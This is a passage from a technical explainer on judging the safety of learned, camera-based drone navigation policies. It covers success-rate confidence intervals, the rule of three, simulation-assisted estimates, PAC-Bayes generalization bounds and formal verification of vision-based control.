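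A test's result can also depend on the direction of approach. The *DECISIVE Benchmarking Data Report* (2023) describes indoor tests in which small drones approach an obstacle head-on, at 45 degrees and sideways. A drone with one forward-facing camera could pass the head-on test and fail the sideways one. The accompanying *DECISIVE Test Methods Handbook* (2022) has separate methods for testing whether drones avoid obstacles and whether they survive hitting them. An assessor should keep those results separate, because a caged drone can fail to avoid a wall and still come away undamaged.

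If the policy detects the net used in the last stage, the drone may be avoiding the net rather than the people behind it. The assessor can check this by repeating each flight with nobody behind the net. If the drone flies the same way both times, flights without a collision are not evidence that it responds to people. A clear plastic screen would be a poor substitute for the net because it adds reflections. People also need to stand well back, since the net stretches when a drone hits it.

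### How far the Delft drone got

Ou and colleagues followed part of this sequence with their event-camera drone. After training, they tested the policy on unseen scenes in a second simulator, Isaac Sim, which traces rays of light to produce realistic images. The policy completed 25 of the 30 bare layouts and 21 of the decorated ones there.

The team also flew other controllers through the same layouts, which helps show whether a score of 25 out of 30 reflects a good policy or easy rooms. A policy that received exact distances completed all 30 bare layouts, so every room had a way through. A simple hand-written controller, which balances the visual motion on either side of the drone, completed only four, so the rooms were not easy.

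The real drone then completed 5 of 5, 5 of 6 and 4 of 6 flights in the three laboratory arenas. Its two crashes in the densest arena resembled the failures in dense simulated rooms, so a developer can study that kind of crash in the simulator without breaking drones. The resemblance also suggests keeping the drone out of dense clutter as an operating condition.

The drone would not have passed the stages above, because it failed in 30% of the decorated layouts and on 3 of its 17 real flights. These failures don't count against the research, since the team was demonstrating a new training method, not seeking approval to fly near people. But the results come from three arrangements of one laboratory with nothing moving in them, so the team did not test the drone in ordinary rooms or near people.

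### What was real in a "real flight"

A report that a visual policy "flew a real drone" may mean that only part of the system was real. *Learning Vision-Based Agile Gap Traversal* (Gerdpratoom, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained to tilt a drone and fly it through a narrow slot. The policy's input comes from two virtual cameras and shows only the outline of the opening. The policy reached a peak success rate of 89% in simulation.

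The team then flew a real 1.279 kg drone through a real gate at four angles, from 45 to 80 degrees, with an average top speed of 3.5 metres per second. Motion capture measured the positions of the drone and the gate, and software used them to draw the outline that a perfect camera would have seen. These outlines replaced images from the drone's cameras.

| Question | Delft drone | Gap-traversal drone |
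|---|---|---|
| Where did the images come from? | A camera on the drone | Software, using motion-capture positions |
| How did the drone know its position and speed? | Onboard sensors | Motion capture |
| What were the obstacles? | Poles, boxes, plants and screens in three arenas | One gate |
| How many flights succeeded? | 14 of 17 | No count given |

The gap flights are good evidence about control, because the motors, the delay and the air were real and the drone had only 6 centimetres to spare on each side even when perfectly aligned. They are no evidence that the drone could find the gate in a camera image with glare, blur or a cluttered background. Gerdpratoom and colleagues state this limitation, but someone who saw only the title or the video could easily miss it.

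Flying the drone on images drawn from measured positions is still a sensible intermediate test. If the drone flies well with drawn images and badly with its own camera, the developer knows vision is the problem. An assessor should accept these flights as a step within the netted stage, then ask for the same flights with the camera.

Published results often omit the number of attempts. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, Abuelsamen found that only 70 of 113 papers report how many trials a success rate is based on. A video of a successful drone flight has the same weakness, because it doesn't show how many other flights failed.

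### How much a success rate can show

A drone that succeeds in 14 of 17 flights has an observed success rate of 82%. Its true rate, the share it would complete over very many similar flights, could be quite different. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. If the same test were repeated many times and an interval calculated each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

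The lower end is the success rate p at which a drone would complete 14 or more of 17 flights only 2.5% of the time:

Σ C(17, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁷⁻ᵏ = 0.025, summed over k = 14, 15, 16 and 17

C(17, k) is the number of ways to choose which k flights succeed. Solving this gives p = 57%, the lower end of the range. The upper end is 96%, the success rate at which a drone would complete 14 or fewer of the 17 flights only 2.5% of the time. The Delft drone's failure rate in those arenas could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 43%.

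| Test of the Delft drone | Observed success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, bare surfaces | 25 of 30 (83%) | 65% to 94% |
| Simulated, decorated | 21 of 30 (70%) | 51% to 85% |
| Real, easiest arena | 5 of 5 (100%) | 48% to 100% |
| Real, longer course | 5 of 6 (83%) | 36% to 99.6% |
| Real, densest arena | 4 of 6 (67%) | 22% to 96% |
| Real, all flights | 14 of 17 (82%) | 57% to 96% |

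A drone that crashes half the time could still get a perfect score in the easiest arena. The close match between the success rates in simulation (83%) and reality (82%) is weak evidence that the drone performs equally well in both, because the true real-world rate could be more than 20 points lower. The results are also weak evidence that the densest arena is harder than the easiest. If the two were equally hard, both crashes would still happen in the densest one 27% of the time by chance.

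Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many flights. For example, 56 successes in 68 flights, the same 82% success rate, would give an interval of 71% to 91%.

For a drone that flies continuously, collisions per minute can be a more useful measure than successes per flight. With its full network, Sadeghi and Levine's drone hit something 10 times in 16.1 minutes across two buildings, or 0.62 times a minute. If collisions happen independently at a steady rate, 10 collisions are compatible with an expected count of 4.8 to 18.4 over that time, or 0.30 to 1.14 a minute.

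Counting collisions per minute can make a slow drone, such as Sadeghi and Levine's, look safer because it covers less ground in that time. That drone collided 10 times in 219 metres, or 4.6 times per 100 metres. An assessor should choose the unit that matches the job, such as collisions per inspection round.

### When no flight fails

A run of flights without a failure doesn't mean the failure rate is zero. If each flight fails with probability p, the chance of n clean flights in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

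(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this formula for small medical trials in which no patient has been harmed. When n is above about 30, the result is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Surgeons also use this shortcut, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to doctors who had not yet seen a particular complication.

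| Clean flights | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Shortcut (3/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Showing that a drone fails less than once in 1,000 flights therefore takes about 3,000 flights without a failure. At 12 flights an hour, that is 250 hours of testing. Even a drone that fails only once in 1,000 flights would still fail about every 50 days if it made 20 flights a day.

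If one of the flights fails, the total needed rises to about 4,700. Some statisticians use a stricter limit. The University of York's *single event*, a note on the same problem, sets the chance at 2.5% instead of 5%, which changes the shortcut to about 3.7/n. An assessor comparing two makers' claims should check that both used the same rule.

These calculations are valid only if the tested drone has the same hardware and software as the one in use, and the test conditions represent the conditions of use. One flight's result must also not affect another's, as it might if a hard landing bends a propeller. The team has to count every flight, including failures it blames on a flat battery or a loose cable, unless it wrote down that reason for exclusion before the tests.

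The team must also fix the number of flights in advance. A drone that fails one flight in ten has only a 4% chance of completing 30 flights in a row, but if the team restarts the count after every failure, it will eventually record 30 successes in a row without improving the drone.

Some newer methods let the tester check the results after every flight and stop at any point. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) shows how to add simulated results to limits of this kind, but demonstrates the method only on synthetic data.

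### Why many flights in one room count for less

Three thousand flights in one room are not 3,000 independent pieces of evidence about other rooms. If the drone avoids the room's only glass door once, it will probably avoid it again, so another flight there provides less evidence about other rooms than a flight in a second room with a different door.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they treat one patient several times. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* pools three trials in which children received repeated dental treatments and none had a harmful reaction. A child who tolerates one treatment will probably tolerate the next, so the paper adjusts the rule of three to account for repeated treatments of the same child.

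A standard adjustment divides the number of flights by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of flights in each room. The correlation ρ is 0 if flights in one room are no more alike than flights in different rooms, and 1 if every flight in a room has the same result. With ρ = 0.5, 300 clean flights give these limits on the failure rate in new rooms of the same kind:

| How the team spread 300 clean flights | Equivalent independent flights | 95% upper limit |
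|---|---|---|
| 1 in each of 300 rooms | 300 | 1% |
| 10 in each of 30 rooms | 55 | 5% |
| 100 in each of 3 rooms | 6 | 40% |
| 300 in one room | 2 | 78% |

An assessor cannot estimate ρ from flights that all succeeded, because there is no evidence of whether failures cluster in particular rooms. The dental researchers had the same problem and reported limits for correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1. An assessor can do the same and check whether the drone still passes at the least favourable value. The tested rooms should also be a random selection from those where the drone might fly, which the mathematical bounds in the next section also assume.

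For a drone that will only work in one room, flights in that room are the best evidence available. But 300 flights on one afternoon share the same sunlight, furniture and sensor calibration. Each flight is more informative if the flights are spread over several weeks, in both mornings and evenings, and the chairs are moved a few times.

### Using simulated trials to narrow the estimate

Simulated flights are cheap, but adding them directly to real ones would bias the result if the simulator is too easy. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), Badithela, Snyder and colleagues correct for this by running some trials twice, once for real and once in a simulated copy of the same situation. The estimate is:

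average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) in the paired trials

Suppose a drone succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated rooms. The team picks 50 of those rooms at random and flies the drone in the real versions, where its success rate is 10 points lower than in the simulated versions of the same 50 rooms. Subtracting this difference from 90% gives an estimated real-world success rate of 80%. Most of the uncertainty in that estimate comes from the 10-point correction, because it is based on only 50 rooms.

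This narrows the interval only if the simulator predicts well which trials will go well. If real and simulated scores both have variance σ² and their correlation is r, the difference between them has variance 2σ²(1 − r). That is smaller than σ², the variance of the real scores alone, only when r is above 0.5. When r is below 0.5, the corrected estimate is noisier than one based on the real scores alone.

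Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a Franka Panda robot arm that picked up objects such as toy kitchen items and placed them on a plate or in a box. They used 60 paired trials and hundreds of extra simulated ones.

| Robot policy and test | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on one object, tested on many | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General-purpose, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
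| General-purpose, three easier starting positions | About −0.05 | None |

Simulated trials narrowed the interval modestly, from 18.7 to 16 percentage points in the most favourable case. Adding more of them eventually stopped helping, because the team had only 60 pairs from which to estimate the correction. With only 60 real flights, the team could not have shown a failure rate below one in 1,000, however many simulated flights it added.

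The test in which simulation did not reduce the number of real trials needed is the most relevant to safety. The robot arm did well from the three easier positions, and the simulator could not predict the small differences that remained. A drone good enough to consider flying near people would also succeed nearly every time, leaving little variation for a simulator to predict. The paired rooms also have to include the important hazards. If none of the 50 real rooms has a glass door, the correction will not account for the effect of glass doors.

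The method also has a practical drawback. The team had only about 120 real objects, so it took the extra simulated ones from a library and had to assume they were similar to the real ones. A drone developer would have to rebuild every paired room in the simulator, which could take longer than the flights it replaced. The method is most attractive when the developer has already filmed and rebuilt the rooms for training.

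### Searching for the conditions that cause crashes

Random tests estimate how often a drone fails, but they are a slow way to find out why. If only one room layout in 50 causes failures, most random tests will pass and reveal nothing about the cause. An assessor can instead search deliberately for the difficult layouts.

Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, did this in simulation for PX4-Avoidance, a conventional camera-based obstacle-avoidance system. They first simulated 2,716 random layouts of two obstacles each, covering a wide range of sizes, angles and gaps. In about 10%, the drone came within 1.5 metres of an obstacle, which the team called a critical test. They then trained a small network to predict the closest distance from the obstacles' sizes and positions. The network is far faster than a full simulation, so the team used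 it to screen large numbers of new layouts and simulated only the most promising, of which 42% were critical.

The network was often wrong, with a typical error of 0.5 metres on layouts like those it was trained on and up to 1.46 metres on other routes, nearly as large as the 1.5-metre threshold. The full simulation corrected these mistakes, so they wasted some tests but did not produce false results. A more serious limitation is that varied layouts often led to similar flights, so a search like this can find the same weakness many times and miss a different one.

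In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) used software to choose the conditions for real tests of a robot arm. They varied the object's position, the table's height and the camera's position. After 30 random trials, the software predicted the score for every untested combination and selected the one expected to be most informative. To check the method, the team had already run all 2,331 combinations over three tasks. When testing was limited to 100 trials, the chosen tests usually matched the accuracy of random testing with 20 to 40 fewer trials.

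For a drone, the factors could be light level, starting direction, gap width and type of obstacle. In Liao and colleagues' tests, changing two factors at once lowered the score by about the sum of the drops from changing each one alone. Errors can compound in flight, so an assessor should not assume the same holds there and should test some combinations of difficult conditions.

The assessor needs one set of random tests to estimate how often the drone fails and a separate set of difficult tests to find its weaknesses. Results from the difficult tests cannot go into the failure rate. If a team picks the 100 worst layouts it can find and the drone crashes in 40, that doesn't mean it would crash in 40% of ordinary flights.

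### Scoring near misses

Recording how close the drone came to hitting something in each flight shows a problem before it causes a crash. A pass-or-fail score does not distinguish a flight that cleared a doorway by 50 centimetres from one that cleared it by 2. Ten crash-free flights that all stayed about 50 centimetres clear are more reassuring than ten in which two came within 5 centimetres.

The drone-testing competition that Shrinah and colleagues used as a benchmark scores each test by how close the drone comes to an obstacle. A test earns 5 points for a distance within 25 centimetres, 2 points between 25 centimetres and 1 metre, and 1 point between 1 and 1.5 metres. The organizers run each test three times and average the points, because even a simulated flight can turn out differently when repeated. A distance of 1.5 metres is close in the competition's 70-by-40-metre area, but in most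 corridors a drone can't avoid flying that close to a wall, so an indoor scale needs smaller distances.

Averaging over a whole flight can hide brief dangerous moments. *ProtoVis-Nav* (2026) reports that a simulated drone collided in 34% of its flights, even though its average clearance was almost 17 metres and it was within half a metre of an obstacle in only 0.37% of camera frames. Most of each flight was in open space, so the few dangerous moments barely affected the averages. The closest distance to an obstacle in each flight would be much more informative.

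Speed matters as well as distance. A drone 20 centimetres from a wall has one second to stop if it is approaching at 0.2 metres per second, but only a tenth of a second at 2 metres per second. The DECISIVE tests therefore record the shortest time to collision along with the shortest distance and the number of collisions. Distances should be measured from the edge of the rotors or guard. The measurements should not rely on the drone's own sensors, which may fail to detect a glass door that the policy also misses.

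Graded scores also make it quicker to compare two versions of a policy. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues developed a method for this in *Beyond Binary Success* (2026). A running total X starts at 1. After each pair of trials, one with each version, the tester updates it:

new X = old X × [1 + ξ(score of version B − score of version A)]

Scores and the stake ξ both lie between 0 and 1, and ξ depends only on earlier results. If B is no better than A, X has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, however long the test goes on. The tester can therefore check after every pair and stop as soon as X reaches 20. For example, if B scores 0.8 and A scores 0.4 each time, and ξ is 0.5, X starts at 1, grows by 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.4), or 20%, per pair, and passes 20 after 17 pairs.

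In five tasks with real robot arms, this method needed 286 trials with graded scores. The best pass-or-fail method needed 376, and a fixed plan of 50 trials per policy and task would have taken 500. In one task, no method produced a decision. The tests did not include drones. The 5% guarantee requires independent trials. To check safety after an update, the tester should swap the versions in the formula, so that a rising total shows the new version is worse.

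### Retesting after each change

A test result applies to the version that flew. Retraining can change every weight in the network, so a new version may crash in a room where the old one never did, even if its average score is higher. Changes that leave the weights alone can matter too. Ou and colleagues' policy receives three recent grids, spaced one decision apart. If a faster processor ran the policy 20 times a second instead of 13.3, the grids would be closer together in time than any it had trained on.

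The team had to make one such change itself, storing each of the network's weights as a less precise 8-bit whole number so that the network would fit on the drone. The compressed version completed 19 of the 30 decorated layouts, compared with 21 for the original. The team considered this loss negligible, and it could be chance, but 30 layouts are too few to rule out a drop of ten percentage points or more.

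They also fed images recorded in flight through the program on the drone and confirmed that it gave the same commands as the original network. This check takes minutes and catches mistakes in converting or installing the software. It cannot show how well a retrained policy flies, because the new policy's commands could take the drone to different places, where its camera would record different images.

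A developer can keep a fixed set of simulated rooms for retesting, including a copy of every situation that has ever caused a crash. How far back to go depends on the change:

- **New weights or a new image encoder:** start again with the held-out simulated rooms.
- **A new camera, processor or flight-controller setting:** measure the delay again, put the change into both simulators and repeat every stage from the second simulator onwards.
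- **A new battery, payload or propeller:** repeat the hover and stopping tests in the netted area, then a preset number of flights in empty rooms.
- **A new safety override:** repeat the real stages, because the override can push the drone away from one obstacle and into another.

The number of flights needed for retesting limits what flights alone can prove. If a developer released new weights every month and wanted to show for each release that the drone fails less than once in 1,000 flights, it would have to make about 100 flights a day without a failure.

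## Using mathematical guarantees for rooms not yet seen

Test flights measure a drone's performance only in the rooms where it flies. Two mathematical methods can support conclusions about untested situations. A generalization bound is an upper limit, proved at a stated confidence, on a policy's average failure rate in new environments from the same source as those sampled. Formal verification tries to prove that a drone cannot crash from any starting point in a stated range, by calculating everything its camera could see and every command the policy could give in response.

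Each proof is about a mathematical model of the drone and its surroundings, so the main question for an assessor is how well the model matches the building.

### How a generalization bound works

The drone studies below use PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct") bounds. The developer needs a sample of N environments, drawn independently from the same source as the ones the drone will meet. An environment is everything outside the drone that affects the flight, such as the layout and any gusts of air. Each flight gets a penalty between 0 and 1. If the penalty is 1 for a collision and 0 for a clean flight, the average penalty is the collision rate.

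The bound covers a set of policies, each with a probability, instead of a single policy. The developer sets the first probabilities, the prior, before looking at the sample. Training then shifts them towards the policies that do well on the sample, which produces the posterior. For each new environment, the drone picks a policy at random according to the posterior. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the probabilities have moved:

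KL = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the prior probability of policy i and pᵢ is its posterior probability. If training leaves these probabilities unchanged, KL is 0. If the developer starts with 50 equally likely policies and ends up always using the same one, KL is ln 50, about 3.9.

With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the sample satisfies this bound:

true average cost ≤ average cost on the sample + √[(KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)]

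The square-root term accounts for overfitting. It grows with the KL divergence because a larger divergence means training has fitted the policies more closely to the sample.

Suppose the policies have an average failure rate of 0.05 in 1,000 sampled rooms, KL is 10 and δ is 0.01. The logarithm is 8.75, so the allowance is √(18.75/2,000), or 0.097, and the limit is about 0.15. The developer can then state with 99% confidence that the average failure rate in new rooms from the same source is at most 15%. The table shows how the limit changes with sample size.

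| Sampled rooms | Allowance | Limit, if the measured cost is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.7 points | 34.7% |
| 1,000 | 9.7 points | 14.7% |
| 10,000 | 3.2 points | 8.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.0 point | 6.0% |

The 99% is the probability of drawing a representative sample, not the proportion of rooms or flights in which the drone succeeds.

A tighter version of the formula, which takes more calculation, gives a limit of 10.4% for the example with 1,000 rooms. A developer with 1,000 more rooms could get a lower limit without PAC-Bayes by flying one finished policy once in each new room. If the policy failed in 50 of them, the ordinary 99% upper limit would be about 7%. PAC-Bayes is useful when rooms are scarce because the same rooms can be used for both training and the guarantee.

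### What the drone studies proved

Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, flew a real drone with a policy that had a guarantee of this kind. The theory first appeared in a 2018 conference paper, and the longer 2020 version added the flights. A 75-gram Parrot Swing flew at 2 metres per second among large cylinders in a netted area 7 metres wide and 18 metres long. It had to avoid the cylinders for five seconds and then land safely.

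The team started with 100 simple steering rules that turn the drone away from nearby obstacles. Each rule uses a weighted sum of the inverse distances in different directions, with its own weights. Training in 1,000 simulated environments allowed the team to guarantee, with 99% confidence, an average success rate of at least 88.6%. The real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights.

These flights are weak evidence about visual policies because the drone had no sensor that could detect obstacles and its steering rules were not neural networks. Motion capture measured the positions of the drone and the cylinders, and a computer on the ground calculated what a 40-ray depth sensor would have measured. The 18 successes in 20 flights are also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 68% to 99%, so they neither confirm nor contradict the 88.6%.

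Later studies used neural networks and depth images, but their drones flew only in simulation. Veer and Majumdar (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using Motion Primitives*, trained a network to steer a quadrotor through a tunnel full of cylinders. The network uses a depth image of 50 by 50 pixels to choose one of 25 short, pre-calculated manoeuvres, then chooses again after each one.

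A network has thousands of weights, so a prior chosen without training would probably give almost no probability to good policies. KL would then be so large that the bound would be useless. With 1,000 rooms, increasing KL from 10 to 100 raises the allowance from 9.7 to 23.3 percentage points. Veer and Majumdar therefore used some of their environments to train the prior and kept the rest for the bound. Agarwal, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning*, trained the prior on computer-generated environments instead, so they could use the whole sample for the bound.

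| Test, at 99% confidence | Sampled environments | Proved limit on average cost | Cost in new environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majumdar and colleagues, simulated wheeled robot | 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| Majumdar and colleagues, real Parrot Swing | 1,000 | 11.4% | 2 failures in 20 flights |
| Veer and Majumdar, simulated drone | 4,000 | 21.6% | 18.4% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, simulated drone | 4,480 | 16.8% | 13.9% |

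In the simulated tests, the proved limit was only about 3 percentage points above the cost that the researchers estimated from thousands of new environments, so the limit is fairly tight when its assumptions hold.

The limits for the two simulated drones are easy to misread as limits on the collision rate, but neither study counted a collision as a cost of 1. Veer and Majumdar set the cost at 1 − t/T, where t is the time of the collision and T is the length of the flight, 12 seconds. A collision after 6 seconds has a cost of 0.5, and one after 11 seconds has a cost of only 0.08. A drone that crashed 9.5 seconds into every flight would have an average cost of 21%, which is within the proved limit.

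The 83.24% guarantee by Agarwal and colleagues has the same weakness. It means that the drone completes an average of at least 83.24% of its 12 manoeuvres before hitting anything. It doesn't mean that 83.24% of flights are free of collisions, although the paper describes the result as the share of environments that the drone navigates successfully. For a drone flying near people, the assessor should ask for a bound that counts any flight with contact as a complete failure.

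### Whether a real room comes from the same source

A policy trained only in simulation has usually learned in rooms that a computer program generated. A bound calculated from those rooms covers only further rooms from the same program, so the proof does not apply to a real office, however many rooms the developer generated. The premise that new rooms come from the same program was close to true in the Parrot Swing flights because the team set up a real space much like the simulated one and supplied perfect distances.

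Agarwal and colleagues try to solve this problem by giving generated and real environments separate jobs:

1. Generate 50 sets of 50 artificial environments and train one policy on each set. The resulting 50 policies, all equally likely, form the prior.
2. Test every policy in digital copies of N real environments and shift the probabilities towards the policies that do best.
3. Calculate the bound from the costs in the N real environments.

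The generated environments affect only the prior, and the limit holds for any prior chosen before seeing the sample. Unrealistic generated rooms therefore make the limit worse but not invalid. In the drone test, the sampled environments had 23 obstacles each, and the team varied the number in generated environments from 10 to 30. Training with 30 gave the best limits. With 980 sampled environments, the limit was 20.9%, compared with 29.8% for the earlier method.

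However, the "real" environments in that test were also simulated. The only real hardware in the study was a robot arm that picked up mugs. The team proved an average success rate of at least 94.6% from a sample of 500 digital mug models. The arm then lifted a real mug in 29 of 30 attempts, with ten different mugs.

Doing the same for a drone would take a large collection of real rooms. Zhang and colleagues spent four to five minutes filming each room for GaussFly, so filming 980 rooms would take 65 to 82 hours, not counting travel or processing. As with test flights, the rooms would have to be chosen at random from those where the drone might fly, so 30 offices on one floor would not count as 30 independent samples.

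Even when the simulated rooms are copies of real ones, the simulator calculates the costs. If it leaves out reflections or sensor delays, the bound doesn't account for the crashes they cause. Majumdar and colleagues point out that a developer could measure the costs on the real robot instead, but they suggest this for tasks such as grasping, where a failure isn't dangerous.

They also derived a bound that allows for a known difference between the sampled source and the new one. In their example, a simulated robot trained mostly among thin cylinders, then had to avoid cylinders whose radius was on average 11 centimetres larger. With 5,000 training environments, the upper bound on cost was 7.0% for the original source and 19.7% for the new one. The estimated true cost in the new environments was 8.2%.

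To use this version, the developer needs an upper limit on the KL divergence between the two sources. The team could calculate it because they had written both programs, but nobody has a formula for the distribution of real kitchens. If real rooms sometimes contain something the simulator never produces, such as a door that reflects the corridor, the divergence is infinite and the method gives no limit.

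### How formal verification follows every possible flight

A generalization bound allows for some failures. Formal verification aims to rule them out within a model, by following all the possible flights from a range of starting points at once:

1. Choose a box of possible starting states, for example every position within 5 centimetres of the middle of a doorway, at speeds from 1.0 to 1.2 metres per second.
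2. Calculate the lowest and highest value that each pixel could have in any image taken from inside the box.
3. Calculate the lowest and highest commands that the network could give for any image within those limits.
4. Use the physics model to find every state the drone could reach by the next step, and enclose them all in a new box.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the end of the flight.

If no box touches an obstacle, the proof covers every flight from the starting box. Test flights cannot do this, because testing 1,000 starting points in the doorway would still leave infinitely many untested.

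The boxes have to include every possible result, but they also include some impossible ones. Suppose one cell of the network calculates 2x − y from two pixels, where x is between 0.2 and 0.4 and y is between 0.1 and 0.3. If the program treats the pixels separately, it calculates a range of 0.1 to 0.7. But if both pixels show the same wall and y is always 0.1 less than x, the true range is only 0.3 to 0.5. The calculated range is three times as wide as the true one, and the excess can grow at every layer of the network and every step of the flight.

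A box that is too wide can touch a wall that no real flight would reach. The result is then "unknown", because the check has not found an actual crash. The usual remedy is to split the starting box into smaller ones and repeat the calculation for each, which multiplies the computing time.

### Bounding the image in a rebuilt room

Calculating the range of possible images is especially difficult because no simple formula gives a real camera's picture at each position. Rebuilding a room with Gaussian splatting provides such a formula, which *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses to calculate limits for every pixel as the camera moves or turns within a given range.

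For one camera position, the program places each coloured blob relative to the camera, projects it onto the image, works out how opaque it is at each pixel and blends the colours from front to back. For a range of positions, Li and colleagues replace each exact number with an upper and a lower limit. Most of the steps are additions and multiplications, which existing software can handle, but two steps needed new methods.

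The first difficulty was the spread of each blob in the image, because calculating a blob's opacity involves inverting a matrix. This is like dividing by a number, and if that number might be close to zero, the result could be enormous. The team replaced the inversion with a series of additions and multiplications around a central value, and added a limit on the error from cutting the series short.

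Sorting the blobs by distance caused a different problem, because the order can change when the camera moves. If several blobs could each be in front, simple limits count them all as the front one, and the pixel can come out impossibly bright. The team removed the sorting by comparing the blobs in pairs:

C = Σᵢ cᵢ αᵢ Πⱼ (1 − αⱼ Iᵢⱼ)

As before, cᵢ is a blob's colour and αᵢ is its opacity. Iᵢⱼ is 1 if blob j is in front of blob i and 0 if it isn't. For a single camera position, comparing blobs in pairs gives the same picture as sorting them. In a small example with three blobs and a moving camera, the calculated upper limit on the red value at one pixel was 0.653 with sorting and 0.575 with pairs. The highest value the team found by trying many camera positions was 0.574.

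The method works on scenes with more than 750,000 blobs, but the limits it produces are often loose. The team measured the gap between the highest and lowest possible colour of each pixel (at most 1.73). For a toy bulldozer seen from a camera that moves by 10 centimetres, the average gap was 0.85, compared with 0.31 in randomly sampled images. For a real garden, it was 1.10, compared with 0.08. Limits that wide allow many pixels to be almost any colour, so the range of possible commands would probably be too wide to prove anything.

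The bulldozer calculation took 45 minutes for an image of 80 by 80 pixels. The Delft drone issues 13.3 commands a second, so a ten-second flight has 133 steps. At 45 minutes a step, computing the images alone for one starting box would take about 100 hours. Li and colleagues left connecting their images to a controller for future work.

Their program can also vary the scene. In one test, it calculated the images for trees standing anywhere within a 1-metre range. A developer could use this to represent a chair that people move around. The proof would still apply to the rebuilt scene, including any wall that the splatting slightly misplaced.

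### Replacing the camera with a learned model

Other researchers train a small network, which they call a world model, to produce the camera image from the state of the system, such as a car's speed and distance from an obstacle. A verifier can compute limits on this network's outputs as it does for the controller, so it can check the whole control loop.

Earlier work used generative adversarial networks (GANs), image generators that take random numbers as an extra input to vary their pictures. These numbers have no physical meaning, but the verifier has to allow for all their possible values at every step. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, removed this random input, so each state gives exactly one image. They also trained the world model to produce images that lead the controller to the same action as real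 images would. In four simulated control tasks, the calculated ranges were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN.

If each state has only one image, the lighting can never change, which is a serious omission for a drone. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) adds inputs for physical conditions such as lighting and weather, and its verifier checks every condition within a stated range.

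Their main test was a simulated car that has to brake before a stationary obstacle. The verifier divides the starting states, with distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, into 10,000 cells. It first searches each cell for a crash by simulating many starting points. If it finds none, it calculates forwards from the cell to prove that the car stops. If that fails, it splits the cell into smaller pieces, calculates several steps at once, or works backwards from a crash to show that the car could not have reached it.

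| System | Numbers describing the state | Image | Length of motion | Starting states decided | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues, pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 96 × 96, grey | 0.4 s | 92% | 800 seconds on an ordinary processor |
| Akinwande and colleagues, braking car, GAN | 2 | 32 × 32, grey | 11.9 s | 100% | 1,043 hours on one graphics processor |
| Akinwande and colleagues, braking car, world model | 2 | 32 × 32, colour | 11.9 s | 82% | 550 hours on one graphics processor |

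The verifier decided a cell if it either proved the car safe or found a crash. In the grey-image test, it proved 6,536 cells safe and found crashes in 3,464. Most of those crashes were unavoidable, because even full braking could not stop the car in time from about 31% of the starting states. The best previous method had left 38% of the cells undecided.

The fully decided test also shows that a complete proof can depend on a poor model. The test used an older GAN, whose pictures scored 0.449 for similarity to images it had not been trained on, compared with 0.823 for the colour world model. A perfect match scores 1. The comparison images also came from a driving simulator, and nobody has proved how far either generator's images can differ from a real camera's. Akinwande and colleagues state that their guarantees hold for the system with the generated images.

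More accurate vision networks can also be harder to verify. In 10 hours of computing, the verifier proved 120 cells safe with a simple image-processing network, but only 10 with a larger network that uses attention, a common way to relate distant parts of an image. The larger network misjudged distances by 17 centimetres on average, compared with 38 centimetres for the simple one. An assessor should therefore check that the maker verified the same network that flies the drone, rather than a simpler substitute.

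### The distance to a furnished room with people

The braking car moves along a line and has one obstacle. A drone flying at a fixed height needs at least five numbers to describe its state: two for position and one each for heading, speed and rate of turn. One walking person adds four more, for position and velocity. Dividing the range of each of these nine numbers into only ten parts gives a billion cells. At the braking car's average of about six minutes per cell, they would take about 100 million hours of computing.

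This is only a rough illustration. A verifier can use large boxes where the drone is far from everything and small ones only where needed. Geng and colleagues do this by splitting each undecided box along the number that most affects the controller's actions. This reduced the undecided share of the pole-balancing task from 22% to 8% in the same computing time. But a furnished room also needs bigger images, and a second person would add four more numbers.

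To prove that a drone never touches anyone, the developer has to assume a limit on how people move, and faster computers don't remove that need. If the limit is a walking speed of 1 metre per second, the proof doesn't cover a child who runs. If the limit allows for running in any direction, the drone may be provably safe only when it is several metres from everyone, which is impossible in most rooms.

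Verification is more practical for a narrow part of the system. A developer might prove that a conventional controller always stops the drone within 80 centimetres, given limits on its speed, delay and braking. Such a proof needs no model of the camera, but it would not show that the drone detects a person in time to start braking.

### Checking the assumptions in a new building

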